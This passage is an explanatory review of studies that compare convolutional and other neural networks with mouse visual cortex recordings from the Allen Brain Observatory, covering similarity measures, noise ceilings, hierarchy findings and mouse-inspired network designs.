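# Comparing deep neural networks with the mouse visual cortex using Allen Brain Observatory data

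## What did the Allen Institute record, and how is a network compared with it?

The Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, runs the Allen Brain Observatory, a public collection of recordings from the brains of laboratory mice. The Observatory's Visual Coding dataset holds the responses of tens of thousands of neurons to photographs, film clips and simple patterns. These neurons are in the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes signals from the eyes. Since 2018 researchers have used the recordings to test whether artificial neural networks, mostly ones trained to recognise objects, represent images the way a mouse's brain does. The results are mixed, and much of the disagreement comes from the recordings themselves and the choice of similarity measure.

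### Why compare a network with a mouse?

Most of these tests use a convolutional network, a program that passes an image through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the outputs from a small patch of the layer below and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, such as setting negative values to zero. The layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position across the image, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, photograph by photograph, to reduce the error in the network's answers. The photographs usually come from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled pictures.

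*Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (Yang and Wang, 2020) traces both the layering and the convolution in deep convolutional networks to what scientists knew about the primate visual system. From 2014, neuroscientists found that networks trained only to name objects predicted the responses of neurons in the monkey's higher visual cortex better than earlier models did. Researchers call such a network task-driven, because it learns a task first and they compare it with neurons only afterwards. A data-driven network learns to predict the recorded responses directly.

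If the primate result reflects something general about vision, it ought to hold in other mammals, and the mouse is the obvious one to try. In *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*, de Vries, Siegle and colleagues (2023) point to the well-established genetic tools for observing and manipulating chosen types of mouse neuron. They also note that the field's older foundations come largely from experiments in which researchers tuned stimuli by hand for one neuron at a time, usually in a single area. Such experiments are poorly suited to testing a model that predicts every neuron's response to every image.

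### The imaging survey

In 2020, Saskia de Vries and colleagues at the Allen Institute published a survey of 59,610 neurons in the visual cortex of 243 adult mice, recorded in 432 experiments. The neurons lie in the primary visual cortex, or V1 (labeled VISp in the data files), where most visual signals enter the cortex, and in five higher visual areas around it, LM, AL, RL, AM and PM (labeled VISl, VISal, VISrl, VISam and VISpm). The survey also samples four cortical layers, which are sheets of cells at different depths and are unrelated to the layers of a network.

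The Allen Institute recorded neural activity using calcium imaging. When a neuron fires, calcium flows into it and makes a fluorescent protein in the cell brighten, which a microscope films. The team used 12 transgenic lines of mice, each of which makes the protein only in a particular population of cells, such as the excitatory neurons of one cortical layer. The mice were awake, with their heads fixed, and could run freely on a disc.

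The mice watched drifting and stationary gratings, sparse noise, film clips and a plain grey screen over three one-hour sessions. They also saw 118 greyscale natural scenes, which are the important stimuli for comparisons with networks. Each scene appeared 50 times for a quarter of a second, with no gap before the next, for a total of about 25 minutes. Fifty is a generous number of repeats for averaging out noise, but 118 images is a tiny sample of what a mouse might see and far fewer than ImageNet contains.

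Because there is no gap between images and the protein's glow fades slowly, the glow from one image continues into the quarter-second of the next. The team therefore ran an algorithm that searches the fluorescence trace for abrupt rises, with a penalty for each one it adds, to produce a short list of "events" and their sizes. A neuron's response to an image is the summed size of its events while the image was on screen. Later papers mostly use these same events, including *MouseNet*, which describes a network with a mouse-like layout.

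### The Neuropixels recordings

Calcium is a slow, indirect signal of neural activity. In *Survey of spiking in the mouse visual system reveals functional hierarchy*, Siegle, Jia and colleagues (2021) added direct recordings of electrical spikes using Neuropixels, thin silicon probes with hundreds of recording sites. They inserted up to six probes at once, aimed at the same six areas, and recorded about 100,000 units from 58 mice. The probes also passed through the hippocampus and the visual parts of the thalamus, which relay signals from the eye to the cortex.

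Their main result was that the mouse's visual cortical areas form a hierarchy, which bears on whether a layered network is a sensible model of them. This wasn't obvious beforehand, because the areas are small and densely interconnected. Anatomists had ranked the areas by tracing their connections, with V1 lowest of the six recorded and AM highest. Across these six areas and two thalamic regions, the delay before a neuron's first spike rose with anatomical rank (r = 0.95), and so did the size of the patch of the visual field that drives it (r = 0.97). However, LM and RL, in the middle of the hierarchy, have anatomical ranks too close to tell apart, and the recordings cover only 6 of the mouse's 16 visual cortical areas.

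The two recording methods give partly different results for the same cortex. In *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging*, Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021) compared 41,578 imaged neurons with 11,030 recorded by the probes, including only excitatory cells and excluding area RL. Neurons' preferences, such as for a grating's speed, were similar in both datasets. However, a larger fraction of neurons responded to the stimuli in the probe recordings, and the imaged neurons appeared more selective, responding to fewer of the images or gratings shown.

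Much of the difference between the two kinds of recording comes from the instruments. A burst of four spikes can produce a calcium event ten times as large as four separate spikes, so imaging exaggerates strong responses and loses weak ones. Probes have the opposite bias, since they easily detect very active cells but miss quiet ones or merge them with their neighbours. When the team converted the spikes into simulated fluorescence, the gap in selectivity shrank. The gap in responsiveness closed only after they also discarded contaminated units and neurons with few events. A network's score on one kind of recording therefore may not hold for the other, even for the same 118 images.

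The part of RL that corresponds to the centre of the visual field often lies on the border with the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. Siegle, Jia and colleagues therefore moved their probe target towards the geometric middle of RL. The imaging survey has no such correction, so some of the cells in its RL sample may belong to touch cortex. A network that predicts the imaged RL cells poorly may be failing on neurons that process touch, which would not be a fault in a model of vision.

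### Why the counts differ

Papers on these data report different numbers of mice and neurons, partly because the dataset grew. The institute released the imaging data in four rounds starting in July 2016, and the Neuropixels data in October 2019. The survey's 2018 preprint, *A large-scale, standardized physiological survey reveals higher order coding throughout the mouse*, reports 221 mice and already includes a comparison with a network. The 2020 publication reports 243 mice. The full release is larger still, with over 63,000 neurons and 14 transgenic lines according to de Vries and colleagues.

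*Organization of Neural Population Code in Mouse Visual System*, a 2018 study, excluded 30 of its 216 mice. Seventeen had abnormal, epilepsy-like activity, a known side effect in some transgenic lines. Twelve had fewer than ten neurons that appeared in all three sessions, and one had too many missing values. Another group could reasonably choose different criteria.

The Allen Institute's guide to the probe data, *Visual Coding — Neuropixels*, uses the term "units" rather than cells because nobody can guarantee that all the spikes in one unit came from a single cell. By default, the institute's software hides units that vanish for part of the session, contain many stray spikes or probably lack a large share of their own spikes. The Allen Brain Observatory's summary sheet, *Visual Coding Neuropixels Dataset* (2019), lists 8,603 units in V1 without these filters and 3,964 with them. Across the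 six visual areas, about 16,400 units remain after filtering, from a survey of 100,000. Only 32 of the 58 mice saw the natural scenes. The other 26 saw a different set of stimuli, with more repeats and no photographs, so a study that compares networks with spikes on the 118 images has a much smaller dataset than the survey's totals suggest.

### Neurons that are hard to predict

The imaging survey's findings are a reason to lower expectations of a model. The team found that 77% of neurons responded to at least one type of stimulus. Yet when they grouped neurons by how reliably each one responded across all the stimuli, the largest group, about 34%, responded reliably to none, and this group was larger in the higher visual areas. Both figures can be true because they use different tests. A neuron counts as responsive if it responds significantly on just a quarter of the showings of its best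 stimulus, even if it doesn't respond to most showings of the other stimuli.

The function of the unreliable third of neurons is unknown. They may respond to images that weren't shown, or to sound, touch or the animal's own running. Either way, a network that receives only the picture can predict little of their activity. The team also found that some of the higher areas specialise in visual motion, which still photographs don't contain.

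They then tried a classical model that describes each neuron as a weighted sum of wavelet filters. Each filter responds to a small striped patch with a certain position, orientation and stripe width. This model is roughly the textbook account of V1. The correlation between predicted and actual responses had a median of about 0.2 and exceeded 0.5 for only 2% of neurons.

A low correlation can mean that the model is wrong or that the neuron is so variable that no model could do better. Telling these apart requires defining the score and then the best achievable score.

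### Representational similarity analysis

There is no natural way to pair the units of a network with the neurons of a mouse, so representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how similar images are to one another in each system. Two images are similar in a brain area if they produce similar patterns of activity across its neurons, and similar in a network layer if they produce similar patterns across its units. RSA measures how well the similarities in the brain area agree with those in the layer.

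Suppose there are three images and four neurons, with these invented average responses:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Wolf | 17 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Brick wall | 11 | 3 | 17 | 9 |

The first step is to correlate the rows, which gives 0.8 for fox and wolf, −0.6 for fox and wall, and 0 for wolf and wall. Subtracting each correlation from 1 gives a distance of 0.2 for fox and wolf, 1.6 for fox and wall, and 1.0 for wolf and wall.

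We can then show the same three images to a network and do the same calculation on one of its layers, which may have thousands of units. If the distances, in the same order, are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.7, they differ from the brain area's distances but have the same ranking, with fox and wolf closest and fox and wall furthest apart. The rank correlation between the two lists is therefore 1. Another layer, one that responds mostly to overall brightness, might give 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, and its rank correlation with the brain area would be −0.5.

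The procedure is the same with 118 images, but there are 6,903 pairs instead of three. RSA's great attraction is that it fits no parameters, so a flexible fit cannot rescue a poor model. Its drawback is that, in its plain form, it includes every neuron, even the third that don't respond reliably to anything. Their noise enters every distance and lowers the score. A network might also contain just the right features for V1 alongside many irrelevant ones, which would lower its score.

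### Neural regression

Neural regression asks for less: can some weighted sum of a layer's outputs predict each neuron? Split the images into a training set and a test set. For one neuron, let *y* be the list of its average responses to the training images, and let *X* be a table with a row for each of those images and a column for each unit in the layer, with all averages subtracted first. Ridge regression, a common choice, picks the weights

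$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\; \lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The left-hand term in the minimum is the squared error. The other term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first layer of VGG16, a 16-layer network that the early mouse comparisons used as their standard, produces about 3.2 million numbers for an image of the usual size, and there are at most 118 images to fit. Without the penalty, infinitely many combinations of weights would reproduce the training responses perfectly, and most of them would fail to predict any other responses. Researchers choose λ by trying several values within the training set, and many also compress *X* to fewer columns beforehand.

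The score comes only from the images left out of the fit:

$$r = \mathrm{corr}\left(y_{\text{test}},\; X_{\text{test}}\,\hat{w}\right)$$

They repeat this for other splits and other neurons, and usually report the median neuron. Regression can give an irrelevant unit a weight near zero and score an unresponsive neuron separately, so it avoids the two complaints about RSA. But a high score shows only that a weighted sum of the layer's units can extract the information, not that the layer is organised like the brain area. RSA and regression can rank the same networks differently without either being wrong.

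### Two ceilings

Both scores are hard to interpret without a ceiling, which split-half reliability estimates from the consistency of the neuron's own responses. Researchers divide the 50 showings of each image into two sets of 25, average the responses in each set, and correlate the two lists of averages across the images. Because each average uses only half the data, they often apply a standard correction, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), to estimate the reliability of the full average. The correction raises a correlation of 0.6 between halves to 0.75.

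Inter-animal consistency measures how well neurons recorded from the same area in other mice predict a given neuron, using the same regression as for the units of a network layer. The rationale is that it is unfair to expect a model to predict the neuron better than other mice's neurons do under the same procedure. This ceiling is normally lower than split-half reliability because mice differ and each recording captures only a small sample of an area's cells.

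The choice between them can reverse the verdict. To take invented numbers again, suppose a network predicts a V1 neuron with a held-out correlation of 0.30, the neuron's split-half reliability is 0.75, and the inter-animal consistency is 0.36. Against the neuron's own reliability the network reaches 0.30/0.75, or 40%, and most of the repeatable response is still unexplained. Against the other mice it reaches 0.30/0.36, or 83%, and looks nearly as good as a mouse. (Some researchers divide by the square root of the reliability, since that is the correlation a noise-free model would reach with noisy averages. Here that gives 35%.)

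I would trust neither percentage without the raw score beside it.

The inter-animal ceiling in particular depends on how many neurons the experimenters recorded. It tends to rise with more mice in the predicting pool. If it rose from 0.36 to 0.50, for example, the same network would drop from 83% to 60% of the ceiling.

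## Do networks trained to recognise objects match the mouse visual cortex?

The idea that mouse neurons resemble units deep in a convolutional network appeared in the imaging survey's June 2018 preprint, *A large-scale, standardized physiological survey reveals higher order coding*. In it, de Vries, Lecoq and colleagues argued that standard models built from local filters could not explain the responses they had recorded. They wrote that the responses were consistent with computation in several successive layers, as in the deeper layers of standard convolutional networks.

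One of their reasons was that whether a neuron responded to natural scenes did not help predict whether it responded to films or gratings. This would be odd if the neurons were simple filters, because a detector of vertical stripes ought to respond to both a vertical grating and a photograph of a fence. A neuron that needs a particular combination of features might respond to the one photograph that contains it but to no grating.

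The abstract of the 2020 publication focuses on classes of neurons that respond reliably to different sets of stimuli. It does not mention convolutional networks or higher-order coding, and the publication's reference list does not include the paper that introduced VGG16. Anyone who wants to cite evidence from the Allen data for a match with VGG16 should therefore use a separate 2019 paper by three of the preprint's authors.

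### Pseudo-depth

In that paper, Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2019), in *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization*, used VGG16 as a yardstick. They compared each brain area with every layer of the network and called the most similar layer the area's pseudo-depth:

$$d^* = \arg\max_{i}\; M(R_{\text{area}}, R_i)$$

Here *R*<sub>area</sub> is a table of responses with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, *R<sub>i</sub>* is the corresponding table for layer *i*, and *M* is a measure of similarity. The similarity score is the value of *M* at the best-matching layer. An area can have a clear pseudo-depth but a low score if it resembles one layer more than the others and even its best match is weak.

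They used two versions of *M*, RSA and singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). SVCCA first compresses each table to the 40 directions in which its responses vary most. It then finds a weighted sum of the area's 40 directions and a weighted sum of the layer's 40 that correlate as strongly as possible across the images. It repeats this until it has 40 pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. The score is the average of the 40 correlations.

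SVCCA can reweight the responses, so some differences that lower an RSA score don't lower an SVCCA score. But it also gives unrelated systems positive scores. With 40 directions per system and only 118 images, their average squared correlation would be about 40/117, or a third. A raw SVCCA score therefore means little without a baseline, which the team obtained by shuffling the images.

They shrank the 118 scenes to 64 by 64 pixels before showing them to VGG16, to approximate the mouse's blurry vision. For the mouse, they averaged each neuron's events over the first half-second after an image appeared. This window allows for slow responses, but it also covers the entire time the next image was shown.

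### Are 118 images and a few thousand neurons enough?

Shi and colleagues checked the method on a case with a known answer by comparing VGG16 with a copy of itself. Using random sets of photographs from a small version of ImageNet, they found that the method matched each layer to its counterpart. With 120 photographs, the results barely depended on which ones they drew. More photographs would have helped SVCCA tell neighbouring layers apart but would have made no further difference to RSA.

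Next they hid most of the copy's units, since an experiment records only a fraction of an area's neurons. This lowered the similarity scores sharply, but with about 2,000 units the scores came close to those for the full layer, and about 1,000 were enough to find the right pseudo-depth. The procedure also worked on VGG19, a similar but slightly deeper network, whose early and late layers matched the early and late layers of VGG16, respectively.

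These tests deal with sampling fairly well, but they can't show that a pseudo-depth means much for a mouse. VGG16 and VGG19 have nearly the same design and the same training, and their units respond identically every time they are given the same image, whereas a mouse's neurons are noisy. The mouse may also have nothing that corresponds to a VGG16 layer, but the procedure will still pick a layer. The team did check the effect of noise by resampling the repeated showings of each image, and their main conclusions held.

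### Middle layers everywhere

All six areas matched layers near the middle of VGG16. They still matched the middle layers when the images were doubled or halved in size, and AlexNet, ResNet18 and two other trained copies of VGG16 gave broadly similar results.

V1 had the lowest pseudo-depth, and the five higher areas had no clear order. Shi and colleagues took this as evidence that the mouse's visual cortex is organised broadly in parallel after V1, rather than as a sequence of stages. The result for V1 is less certain than they suggest in their summary. They list it among the findings that hold under both measures, but when discussing image resolution they say that V1 comes earlier under SVCCA and not under RSA. They also acknowledge that the SVCCA difference could arise because V1 neurons respond to smaller patches of the image, as units in a network's early layers do.

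RL and AM had the lowest similarity scores. The team hypothesised that these areas do a different kind of processing, so a network trained on another task might match them better. For RL, a simpler explanation is that the imaging sample may include touch cortex. That doesn't explain AM's low score, but noise might. The higher areas have a larger share of neurons that don't respond reliably to any stimulus, and the team pooled all the neurons in each area without removing the unreliable ones. Pooling also seems to have affected the results for LM and PM, where, under RSA, some single cortical layers resembled VGG16 more than the whole area did.

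### Random weights

A match with the middle of VGG16 doesn't show that learning to name objects produced it. The obvious control is the same network with its weights left at their random starting values. Cadena, Sinz and colleagues (2019) ran this control in *How Well Do Deep Neural Networks Trained on Object Recognition*. They used several layers of an ImageNet-trained convolutional network to predict the responses of thousands of neurons to natural images. The recordings appear to be their own and not the Allen Institute's, because they write of "the areas we recorded" and list four (V1, LM, AL and RL), while the Allen survey has six.

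The trained network predicted the neurons' activity better than a classical model of visual neurons, but the random network did just as well as the trained one. The team also found no sign that successive visual areas corresponded to successive network layers. They concluded that training on object recognition gives no better features for describing the mouse visual system than a random network does, and that researchers may need to train networks on tasks mice use vision for.

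An untrained convolutional network can predict some brain activity because much of its structure doesn't depend on training. Even random filters pass over the whole image, layer after layer, and produce thousands of varied local features. The regression then learns which of these features to use for each neuron.

### Ninety-one architectures, trained and untrained

One architecture is weak evidence for a general claim about training. *Neural Regression, Representational Similarity, Model Zoology & Neural Taskonomy at Scale* (Conwell, Mayo and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on the Allen imaging data with 91 architectures, each both trained and untrained. The architectures included transformers, which let every part of an image influence every other part from the first layer, and other designs that don't rely on convolution.

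They kept only excitatory neurons, then excluded any whose strongest responses to the scenes depended significantly on how fast the mouse was running, and finally any with a split-half reliability below 0.8. This left 6,619 neurons, about one in nine of the survey's total. The selection removes much of the noise that affects the earlier RSA scores, but the results describe only a minority of the mouse's visual neurons, whose responses are unusually reliable.

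For the regression, they compressed each layer to 4,096 random combinations of its outputs and fitted a ridge regression to each neuron. Because there were only 118 images, they used a mathematical shortcut that gives the same result as fitting on 117 images and predicting the response to the one left out, for each image in turn. They also computed RSA on the same neurons and images. Under both measures, a network's score for an area is that of its best layer.

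Under regression, the untrained version matched or beat the trained one in 17 of the 91 architectures. These included VGG16, which Conwell and colleagues identify as the network in the 2019 study, as well as the three other VGG networks, AlexNet and three DenseNet networks. The earlier result therefore replicates on different recordings, but depends on the choice of architecture. Across all 91 pairs, training gave a clear advantage (a standardised difference of 0.81). Under RSA, the untrained version never beat the trained one, and the difference was far larger, at 2.36.

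This settles much of the dispute over random networks. Regression, unlike RSA, can ignore a layer's irrelevant features, so training seems to change the mix of features more than whether the useful ones are present.

Two further results suggest that convolution is what makes random networks so good. The gap between trained and untrained versions under regression was largest in the transformers and in another design without ordinary convolution, the MLP-Mixers. And when the team tried random features with no convolution at all, as a baseline, these predicted nothing:

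| Features | Regression score | RSA score |
|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features (no convolution) | −0.014 | 0.011 |
| Gabor filters (striped patches on a grid) | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Gist (a compressed summary of the Gabor outputs) | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| ResNet50, trained to name objects | 0.184 | 0.415 |
| ResNet50, trained without labels | 0.182 | 0.422 |

ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, scores more than twice as high as the Gabor filters under regression, so the networks add something to the textbook account of V1. How much they add is less certain. The wavelet model in the Allen survey, which uses similar filters, reached a median correlation of about 0.2. That figure isn't directly comparable because it comes from different neurons and a different fitting procedure, but it suggests that such filters can do better than the Gabor baseline here.

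### Better at ImageNet, no better at mice

In monkeys, networks that classify ImageNet photographs more accurately have tended to predict neurons better. Conwell and colleagues found no significant such trend in the mouse. EfficientNets had some of the highest ImageNet accuracies in the survey but middling or poor scores on some of the mouse comparisons. The best architecture overall was Inception-ResNet-V2, a convolutional hybrid.

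Deeper networks scored slightly higher, with a rank correlation of about 0.2 between the number of layers and the score under either measure. I would not take this as strong evidence about mice, because each network's score is its maximum over layers, so a network with more layers has more chances at a high score.

The team also tested the Taskonomy networks, which share one architecture and differ only in which of 24 visual tasks they learned. One of these, trained to divide a flat image into regions without naming them, had the highest RSA score in the study, 0.538 in area AL. Object recognition and segmentation that names the regions came next in the overall RSA ranking. Under regression, the leading tasks were mostly simpler ones, such as filling in missing parts of an image.

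The three leading tasks under RSA are also among the five that other researchers had earlier found most useful for teaching simulated agents to navigate. Conwell and colleagues suggest that the mouse's visual code may serve navigation. The idea is reasonable, but the overlap between two short rankings is weak evidence for it.

The Taskonomy results also bear on RL and AM. If those areas did a different kind of processing, one would hope to find a task that suited them better than it suited V1. The team found that much the same tasks ranked highest in every area. Either the areas differ less than the hypothesis requires, or none of the 24 tasks resembles the processing that distinguishes them. The team thought it more likely that computer vision tasks don't correspond closely to the tasks of a mouse.

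### How close is close?

The best of more than a hundred networks reached a record RSA score of 0.538 in the area it matched best, about 60% of the ceiling set by that area's split-half reliability of 0.89.

The regression scores are much further from the neurons' own reliability. On average, the best layers fell 0.73 short of split-half reliability and 0.10 short of inter-animal consistency. Conwell and colleagues describe the networks as "only slightly less accurate" than a model made of other mice's neurons. But these neurons' reliability was about 0.9 in every area, so the gaps imply an average score of roughly 0.17 for the networks and 0.27 for the model made of other mice's neurons. By these estimates, the networks' score is a little over 60% of that model's score and less than 20% of the neurons' own reliability.

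The gap of 0.10 is large relative to the ceiling of 0.27, although it is small on a scale that runs to 1. The low ceiling means that even the recorded neurons of other mice, when fitted on 118 images, fail to predict most of a reliable neuron's activity.

### Is there a hierarchy?

Shi and colleagues found no order among the areas above V1, and Cadena and colleagues found none among the four areas they studied. Conwell and colleagues, however, report a hierarchy. For each network, they found the layer that best matched each area and scored its depth from 0 (the first layer) to 1 (the last). The best-matching layers were typically about a third of the way in, and they were deeper for areas that anatomists and physiologists place later in the hierarchy. Every significant difference between two areas was in the expected direction.

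The effect is statistically significant but very small. The team measured its size with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every network ranks the areas in the same order and close to 0 if the networks have no order in common. W was 0.04 under regression and 0.06 under RSA. With many networks, W nearly equals the average rank correlation between pairs of networks, so one network's ranking of the six areas is almost useless for predicting another's.

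The three studies' results differ less than their conclusions. All three sets of results would fit the description "broadly parallel, with a slight gradient". A trend this faint shows up only as an average over many networks, so a study of one or five networks could easily miss it.

It would also be compatible with the steep hierarchy that Siegle, Jia and colleagues found in the Neuropixels recordings. They based that hierarchy on response delays and how much of the visual field each neuron responds to, and signals can pass through areas in sequence without the features becoming much more complex at each step.

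Patch size could also explain the slight gradient. Units in deeper layers of a convolutional network respond to larger patches of the image, so an area whose neurons respond to larger patches may match a deeper layer for that reason alone. To separate the effect of patch size from that of prior processing, one would need to compare layers whose units respond to patches of the same size but come after different amounts of processing.

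## Does a network designed for the mouse match better?

Engineers built VGG16 and most of the other networks above to recognize objects in sharp photographs. A mouse has blurrier vision and a visual cortex with fewer stages, and it learns to see without labeled examples. Between 2021 and 2023, three groups tried to make networks more like the mouse, and later studies tested some of the same networks against other Allen recordings.

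### Copying the anatomy

MouseNet is the most literal attempt to design a network for the mouse. The three-person team from the pseudo-depth study built this convolutional network with two colleagues. *MouseNet* describes a layout in which signals pass from the thalamus to V1, then through five areas in parallel, and finally into the postrhinal cortex (VISpor). This layout follows the anatomists' ranking, which puts the five parallel areas at similar levels. Within each area, signals travel from layer 4 to layer 2/3 to layer 5. The team left out AM and PM because they considered them less involved in recognising objects, so only four of the six areas in the Allen survey have a counterpart in the model.

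Cell counts set the size of each layer. The input is 64 by 64 pixels because V1 covers roughly 60 by 90 degrees of the visual field and a mouse can resolve at most half a cycle per degree, which requires one pixel per degree. Each channel in a convolutional layer is a map of the whole image made with one filter. The number of channels is the number of excitatory neurons divided by the number of positions in the map. Layer 4 of V1 has about 108,600 excitatory neurons and 4,096 positions, so it gets 26 channels. Layer 4 of VISpl, one of the smaller areas, gets only three.

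Tracing experiments set the wiring. A neuron receives most of its input from cells near one point in the source layer and less from cells further away, so the team modelled the probability of a connection as a bell curve:

$$P(r) = p\,\exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

Here *r* is the distance from the centre of the input region, *p* is the peak probability and *w* is the width. For links between areas, they estimated *w* from a connection map built on 428 tracing experiments, and *p* by assuming that each neuron receives 1,000 inputs from other areas. For links within an area they had to borrow some measurements from mouse auditory cortex and cat V1. They then kept each weight at random with probability *P* and deleted the rest, which left about 87,000 convolutional weights. VGG16 has 14.7 million. (For two connections the estimated peak probability came out above 1, and they rounded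 it down.)

The team trained MouseNet on ImageNet. It classified about 37% of test images correctly, against 60% for VGG16 at the same low resolution. They then used RSA to compare both networks with the calcium recordings from V1, LM and AL, the areas with the most reliable neurons. MouseNet's best layers were about as similar to the mouse as VGG16's. That is respectable for a network with under 1% of VGG16's convolutional weights, but the mouse-based anatomy produced no clear gain. The model's areas also didn't match the mouse areas they were named after. MouseNet's V1 layers were more similar to layer 2/3 of the mouse's LM than MouseNet's LM layers were.

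In both MouseNet and VGG16, similarity to the mouse peaked early or midway through training, while accuracy on ImageNet kept rising. The team took this as a sign that naming ImageNet objects is the wrong task for a model of the mouse. Because both networks showed this pattern, MouseNet's wiring is unlikely to be the cause.

The anatomy did seem to help with the properties of single units. After training, MouseNet's units were closer to real neurons than VGG16's were in how selective they were for particular photographs and for the orientation of gratings.

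### Two pathways and a prediction task

The primate visual cortex divides into a ventral pathway, which supports recognition, and a dorsal pathway, which supports movement. The division is less clear in mice. In *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021) asked whether a single training task could produce both kinds of pathway in one network.

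Their task was contrastive predictive coding. The network turns a video clip into a series of codes and predicts later codes from earlier ones. Training pushes each prediction towards the actual code and away from other codes, so it needs no labels. The clips came from UCF101, a collection of videos of human actions.

They compared an ordinary network with one that splits into two identical branches after its first layer and rejoins them at the end. Each branch has half the channels, so both networks have the same total number of channels, but the split network has fewer weights (285,000 against 435,000).

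They used Allen calcium recordings from layers 2 and 3 of five mouse visual areas, leaving out RL, made while the animals watched a 30-second film. They chose film because photographs activate motion-sensitive areas poorly. They applied RSA to half-second blocks of the film and expressed each score as a share of the similarity between mice. Based on earlier anatomical work, they treated LM as the most ventral area and AM as the most dorsal. V1 and PM responded more like LM, and AL responded more like AM.

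The single-pathway network matched the ventral areas better than any of the controls, but it matched AM no better than an untrained network. With two pathways, one branch came to resemble the ventral areas and the other the dorsal areas, and the match to AM rose well above the untrained level. The evidence for the second pathway comes mainly from AM, since the match to AL hardly improved and the matches to LM and PM got slightly worse.

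The controls strengthen that case. When the team trained the same two-branch network to name the actions in the same videos, both branches became ventral-like and neither matched AM. So two branches and video are not enough without the predictive task. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet matched AM worse than an untrained network did. In the network trained on the predictive task, the ventral-like branch was better at naming objects, and the dorsal-like branch was better at judging which way a cloud of dots was moving.

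Bakhtiari and colleagues suggest that identical branches come to differ because predicting video requires recognising a shape however it moves and recognising a motion whatever is moving. In a single pathway these two demands compete, and the pathway learns shape at the expense of motion. The design does not determine which branch takes which role, but in a follow-up, Bakhtiari and Richards (2022) found that they could control this by first training one branch to estimate the viewer's own motion.

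A later test was less favourable. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Feedback Spiking Network Captures Dynamic and Static Representations*, ran the two-pathway network on Neuropixels recordings of two films. They compared it with networks trained to name actions, including their own, whose units emit discrete pulses and whose later stages feed back to earlier ones. The scores are shares of a split-half ceiling:

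| Network | 30-second film | 120-second film |
|---|---|---|
| Two-pathway, predictive | 42.4% | 27.9% |
| CORnet, recurrent | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Spiking, no feedback | 55.0% | 15.2% |
| Spiking, with feedback | 63.3% | 45.9% |

Training on labels gave higher scores here than training on prediction, the reverse of the 2021 result. But Huang and colleagues averaged over all six areas, so their scores can't test the claim about AM. They also compared responses frame by frame, while Bakhtiari and colleagues used half-second blocks. The networks differ in memory too. The two-pathway network sees a fixed number of frames at a time, while the recurrent networks carry information forward through the whole film. The spiking network without feedback was trained on the same labels but scored worst of all on the longer film, so memory may explain more of the gap than labels do.

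### Resolution, depth and training task

MouseNet and the two-pathway network each differ from VGG16 in several ways, so it is hard to say which differences helped. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (Nayebi, Kong and colleagues, 2023) compared about fifty networks that varied in image resolution, architecture and training task.

To decide how to map a network onto neurons, the team first looked for the method that best predicts the responses of one mouse's neurons from those of other mice. Partial least squares regression did best, and pairing each neuron with its single best counterpart generally did worst. The regression compresses the source responses into a few weighted sums (25 here), chosen to vary together with the target responses, and predicts from those. The team then used it to predict neurons' responses from network layers, fitting on 59 of the 118 images and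 testing on the other 59.

Their main results come from 1,731 Neuropixels units. Each score is the median correlation between predicted and actual responses, adjusted upwards for noise in the neuron and in the fit. The team reports scores as percentages, so 41.3% means a correlation of 0.413, which explains much less than 41.3% of the variance.

| Network | Image width (pixels) | Training | Neuropixels | Calcium |
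|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 224 | Labels | 26.0% | 20.4% |
| VGG16 | 64 | Labels | 33.2% | 27.1% |
| VGG16 | 64 | Contrastive | 37.8% | 28.7% |
| AlexNet | 64 | Labels | 37.3% | 30.3% |
| AlexNet | 64 | Contrastive | 41.3% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 64 | Labels | 38.2% | 31.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 64 | Contrastive | 39.9% | 31.6% |
| MouseNet | 64 | Labels | 31.1% | 25.9% |
| MouseNet | 64 | Contrastive | 36.0% | 30.1% |
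| Four-layer network | 64 | None | 32.8% | 28.7% |

Resolution made the biggest difference. Shrinking the images raised VGG16's match from 26.0% to 33.2%, nearly half of the total improvement from the original VGG16 to the best network. When the team trained two contrastive networks at different resolutions, the match improved as the images shrank to around 64 pixels, then worsened at smaller sizes. Smaller images may match better because they mimic the mouse's blurry vision, or because each unit's patch covers more of the scene. These experiments don't separate the two effects.

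The evidence on depth is weaker. Replacing VGG16 with AlexNet, which has eight layers, raised the score from 33.2% to 37.3%, but the two also differ in other ways, such as filter size. ResNet-101, with about a hundred layers, scored slightly higher than AlexNet when both learned from labels, and slightly lower when both had contrastive training. Networks with fewer than 18 layers match monkey data less well than those with at least 50. The mouse results support the claim that shallow networks are enough, but they don't show that extra depth does harm.

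A recent result on other data points the other way. In *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) describe the network that won the neural-prediction track of a 2025 competition, which used recordings of more than 19,000 neurons in mice navigating a virtual scene. The network had 16 convolutional layers, and they attribute its success to its depth and capacity. But it also had over ten times as many weights as their simpler navigation network, so the result can't separate the effect of depth from that of size. It performed best after about 200,000 training steps, though they trained it for 1.14 million. MouseNet also peaked early in training.

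The remaining improvement, from 37.3% to 41.3%, came from contrastive training. The version that worked best, instance recognition, crops, flips and recolours an image and turns the result into a code of 128 numbers. The network must then tell the stored code of the same image, *v*, from the stored codes *v<sub>j</sub>* of 4,096 other images. Training minimises

$$L = -\log h(v) - \sum_{j=1}^{4096} \log\bigl(1 - h(v_j)\bigr)$$

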